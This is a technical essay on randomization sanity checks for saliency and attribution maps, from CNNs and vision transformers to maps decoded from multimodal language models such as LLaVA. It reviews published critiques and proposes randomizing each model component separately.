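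The label test compares the maps from two copies of each network, one trained on the correct labels and one on shuffled labels. The second copy reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images, which it could only do by memorizing them individually, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The test used small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, not on ImageNet.

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the $n$ positions:

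$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between position $i$'s ranks in the two maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps within small windows. If the scores in a window have means $m$ and $m'$, variances $v$ and $v'$, and covariance $k$, then

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2mm'}{C_1+m^2+m'^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2k}{C_2+v+v'}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps.

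The plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed too.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high throughout the cascade, close to that of the two guided methods. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have large areas near zero, which makes any two of them look alike within a small window.

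For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the bird was still visible in the maps after several steps of the cascade, but the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones. If four positions score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards, the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but only 0.2 for the signed scores. For decoded maps we should keep the signs, as in the deletion tests.

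The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. A decoded map doesn't multiply by pixel values, but a patch token can still carry the patch's colours and edges through the skip connections.

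### What the critics changed

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that whether a method passes a randomization test can depend on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, trained and random networks can respond only to the digit, so their maps may agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld tested this with pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where the label always came from one group of classes. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on the pairs. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in this network but both objects in a random one, so it passed the check it had originally failed. They conclude that the original failures may come from the task, and that a carefully run check may be too weak to separate good methods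 from bad ones. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it gives good reason to test decoded maps on photographs with two objects.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the weight test with a deletion test on three convolutional networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods on the weight test but clearly better on the deletion test, which replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones.

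They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that noise gets an excellent score. A map of random numbers has a covariance and an SSIM of about zero with the next map. Pixel gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass.

The other is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others. Suppose one group of features is ten times as active as another of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, if the stronger group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original pattern. Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with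 the original ones and the relevance maps barely changed. A vision transformer has two skip connections in every layer, so we should expect the same there.

A result from *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also shows why a lower correlation isn't always better. After a network's last layer was randomized, leave-one-out had the highest rank correlation of the seven methods tested, at 0.49, compared with 0.30 for the gradient. Yet leave-one-out measures the model's behaviour more directly than a gradient does, because it removes parts of the input and records how the output changes.

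Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that randomizing from the input upwards would be more informative, since it removes the strong activations that survive a top-down cascade.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adopts that order in two revised tests. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) adds slight noise to the image and averages the maps over 50 noisy copies before comparing them. This removes some of the advantage of noisy methods, but the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

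Efficient MPRT makes no direct comparison between the maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins:

$$\xi=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b,\qquad q=\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. A positive $q$ means the map became more disorderly after all the weights were randomized. No method was best on every network and dataset.

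I would not rely on this version for decoded maps, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved the high scores from the cat to the ceiling, $q$ would still be zero.

### Vision transformers

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) probably reports the closest published equivalent to a test of a decoded map. It introduces the Hindered Transformer, in which patch tokens can't attend to one another. The class token collects information from the patches, and the feed-forward layers never process it. The class score is therefore an exact sum of patch contributions, and the contribution map shows each patch's share after it passes through the classifier's output head. This design lowers accuracy, with the Base size reaching 75.0% on ImageNet compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B.

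Jeanneret and colleagues randomized the model's weights from the output head downwards. The rank and Pearson correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off, so the map clearly passes a yes-or-no check of whether it depends on the weights. But every patch's share is computed through the head, so randomizing the head is enough to scramble the map, and randomizing the lower layers afterwards can add little evidence about whether the map depends on them.

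The study applied rollout and Grad-CAM to the same model but compared them only by insertion and deletion. On ImageNet, starting from a blurred image, the insertion scores were 0.58 for the model's own map, 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 0.45 for rollout. We can't infer from these scores how rollout or Grad-CAM would respond to random weights.

We can partly predict from rollout's formula how its map will respond to randomization. Rollout doesn't use the output head, so randomizing the head leaves its map unchanged. The next step in a top-down cascade randomizes one of the 12 attention matrices, and the other 11 still shape the map. Rollout would therefore change slowly, while a decoded map would change at once. This difference comes from which weights each method uses, so it shouldn't count in favour of decoding.

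For Grad-CAM, the result depends on the version. Many implementations use the normalized tokens that enter an attention step as features. Wall and colleagues found the same choice in a widely used software library. If the features come from layer 8, randomizing layers 9 to 12 changes the weights Grad-CAM gives them but not the features themselves. A report that Grad-CAM passes therefore means little for a vision transformer unless the paper gives the layer, the gradient target and the treatment of the class token.

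### Randomizing one part at a time

For a decoded map, the top of the cascade is the output matrix, the text vector or the unembedding matrix. Replacing it with random numbers removes the direction that represented "cat", so the word readout is almost guaranteed to fail. Passing this step therefore only confirms that the method uses that matrix or vector.

A map made with a random direction may still show the outline of the cat. Suppose every cat patch has the same vector $u$ and every sofa patch has the same vector $v$. A random direction $r$ gives the cat patches the score $r\cdot u$ and the sofa patches $r\cdot v$. These scores almost always differ, so the map separates cat from sofa perfectly. The cat and the sofa are equally likely to score higher, so the signed correlation with the original map averages 0 over many draws, even though it is 1 or −1 in each draw. Real tokens vary much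 more than this, but we should still report individual draws as well as their average.

It is more informative to keep the output matrix and randomize another part of the model. In a multimodal language model, the possible results are:

| Part randomized | If the map disappears | If the map survives |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | The map depends on learned image features, or the later parts can't handle the unfamiliar input | Colours, edges or patch positions are enough to produce it |
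| Adapter | The adapter's training connects image features to the word | The encoder groups similar patches, and the outline doesn't depend on a learned link to the word |
| Middle layers of the language model | These layers make the word readable, or their random output drowns it | The word was readable earlier, and skip connections carried it past these layers |
| Unembedding matrix | Expected | Almost any direction separates the object from the background |

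If the map stays the same after we randomize the middle layers, that would not count against it. In the translator experiments with VisLens, object names appeared about as often before the first language-model layer as after the last, so the middle layers may add little for some objects. It would be much worse if the map stayed the same after we randomized the vision encoder, because the map would then not depend on what the encoder learned about cats.

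The size of the random weights also matters. If a random layer adds much longer vectors than the trained layer did, it can make a readable word unreadable. We can reduce this effect by shuffling the trained numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps their distribution. We should also record how much the model's answer changes, because a faithful map should barely change if randomizing a layer barely affects the answer.

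The label test takes a lot of compute for CLIP because it means training from the start on images with shuffled captions. It takes less for LLaVA, whose first training stage updates only the adapter. We could repeat that stage with shuffled captions and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. We would need to shuffle the captions separately for each image. If we swapped "cat" and "sofa" throughout the data, the model would learn the swapped names, and its map for "sofa" would correctly mark the cat.

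### How a map can pass and still be unfaithful

A map decoded from the last layer of a language model can pass all of these tests without showing anything the model used. The last layer's feed-forward network updates each visual token after the text tokens have attended to it for the last time. If we randomize that network for the visual tokens alone, the decoded map changes, perhaps completely, but the answer stays the same. The map therefore depends on weights that did not affect the answer through those tokens.

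A map that consistently highlights the background instead of the object can also pass the weight randomization test, because randomizing the weights can destroy either pattern.

A small change to a method can also turn a failure into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input maps and layer-wise relevance maps to use the scores of all labels and drop pixels that seem irrelevant to the chosen one. The modified maps pass both tests and may well be an improvement, but passing doesn't by itself show that they found the pixels the model relied on. A review of evaluation methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), describes sensitivity to a model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

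### Controls that leave the weights alone

Changing the word takes much less work than changing the model. On a photograph of a cat on a sofa, we can score the maps for "cat", "sofa", "dog" and "bicycle" against the cat's mask. If the "bicycle" map fits the mask as well as the "cat" map does, the method marks whatever stands out. If the "dog" map fits but the "bicycle" map doesn't, the method probably responds to animals in general. We need both related and unrelated absent words, because an unrelated word alone makes the test too easy.

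To check whether a lens responds to the word at all, Feucht and colleagues compared photographs that contain an object with random ones that don't, for each COCO category. Their verbalization lens separated the two groups more widely than the raw logit lens did, especially in the early and middle layers. Building the lens from all the attention heads instead of only the text-reading ones gave a weaker effect. This supports their choice of heads for detecting objects, but in their localization test on the larger model, random heads performed much closer to the chosen ones.

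Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compare a correct match with a random one throughout their study. They argue that similarities between long vectors are hard to interpret on their own. For a representation $h$, they therefore test whether

$$\text{sim}(h,\ \text{matching item}) > \text{sim}(h,\ \text{random item}).$$

In 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, for example, true translations were still more similar after the average similarity of mismatched sentences was subtracted at each layer. The difference was clearest in the middle layers.

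They apply the same idea to LLaVA's patches, using segmentation labels. The patches match their true label far better than a random one. This is good evidence that the decoded words depend on the image's content, and that "cat" doesn't score highly merely because it is a common word.

How well this test measures localization depends on how the random label is chosen. In a photograph that is half cat and half sofa, every patch could give a probability of 0.3 to "cat", 0.3 to "sofa" and almost nothing to other words. Every patch would then match its true label far better than a random label such as "bicycle", even though the map for "cat" is flat. Drawing the wrong label from another part of the same photograph would reveal this problem, because each patch would score the same for "cat" and "sofa".

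We can also replace the word's direction with the unembedding row of a random vocabulary entry. This is better than drawing random numbers because the rows may have a component in common. We compute the localization score of the real word's map and of maps for, say, 99 random entries. If four of those score at least as high as the real word, the chance of a result this good from a randomly drawn entry is about $(4+1)/(99+1)=0.05$. For a whole benchmark, we would average the scores over the photographs before comparing them.

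Shuffling a map's scores among its patches shows how well a map with the same scores would do by chance. But it breaks the map into isolated specks, which makes the real map look better than it should. Shifting the whole map sideways and wrapping it around at the edge keeps the high-scoring areas intact. Using another photograph's map does too, and also keeps any bias toward the centre.

A different test is to shuffle the patches of the photograph itself. If we move the cat patches to the corners and run the model again, the high scores should move with them. High scores that stay in the middle must come from the positions. But the encoder was never trained on such scrambled pictures, so if the high scores disappear altogether, the result is hard to interpret.

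### The experiment that would settle more

We can't infer from tests on the Hindered Transformer how decoded maps behave in CLIP or LLaVA, because patch tokens in those models exchange information freely. A direct test would use LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 500 COCO photographs, each with two labelled objects, and make a decoded map for each object's name. It would then repeat this after randomizing the vision encoder, the adapter, the middle layers and the unembedding matrix separately, with five random draws for each. This would require 10,000 forward passes plus 500 with the original weights, and no training.

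The comparison should include the image encoder's contribution map, rollout, raw attention from the answer and a fully specified version of Grad-CAM. We would have to supply the original text for the maps that start from the answer, because a randomized model will probably write nonsense. Changes to the language model can't affect maps from the image encoder, so we should compare those maps only when we randomize the encoder.

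For each photograph and random draw, we should report the signed rank correlation with the original map, the average precision against each object's mask, and the change in the answer's probabilities. The rank correlation needs a baseline from the maps of other photographs. If the maps for photographs of two unrelated cats have a correlation of 0.3 because both cats sit near the centre, a correlation of 0.3 after randomization means nothing specific to the photograph survived.

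The average precision would help separate two outcomes that can have similar correlations. For example, after we randomize the adapter, the map for "cat" might still correlate moderately with the original. If the map now fits the sofa as closely as the cat, the adapter's training supplied the link to the word. If it still fits only the cat in nearly every draw, something other than the adapter's training is producing the map, and we should check the code for errors before looking for an explanation in the model.
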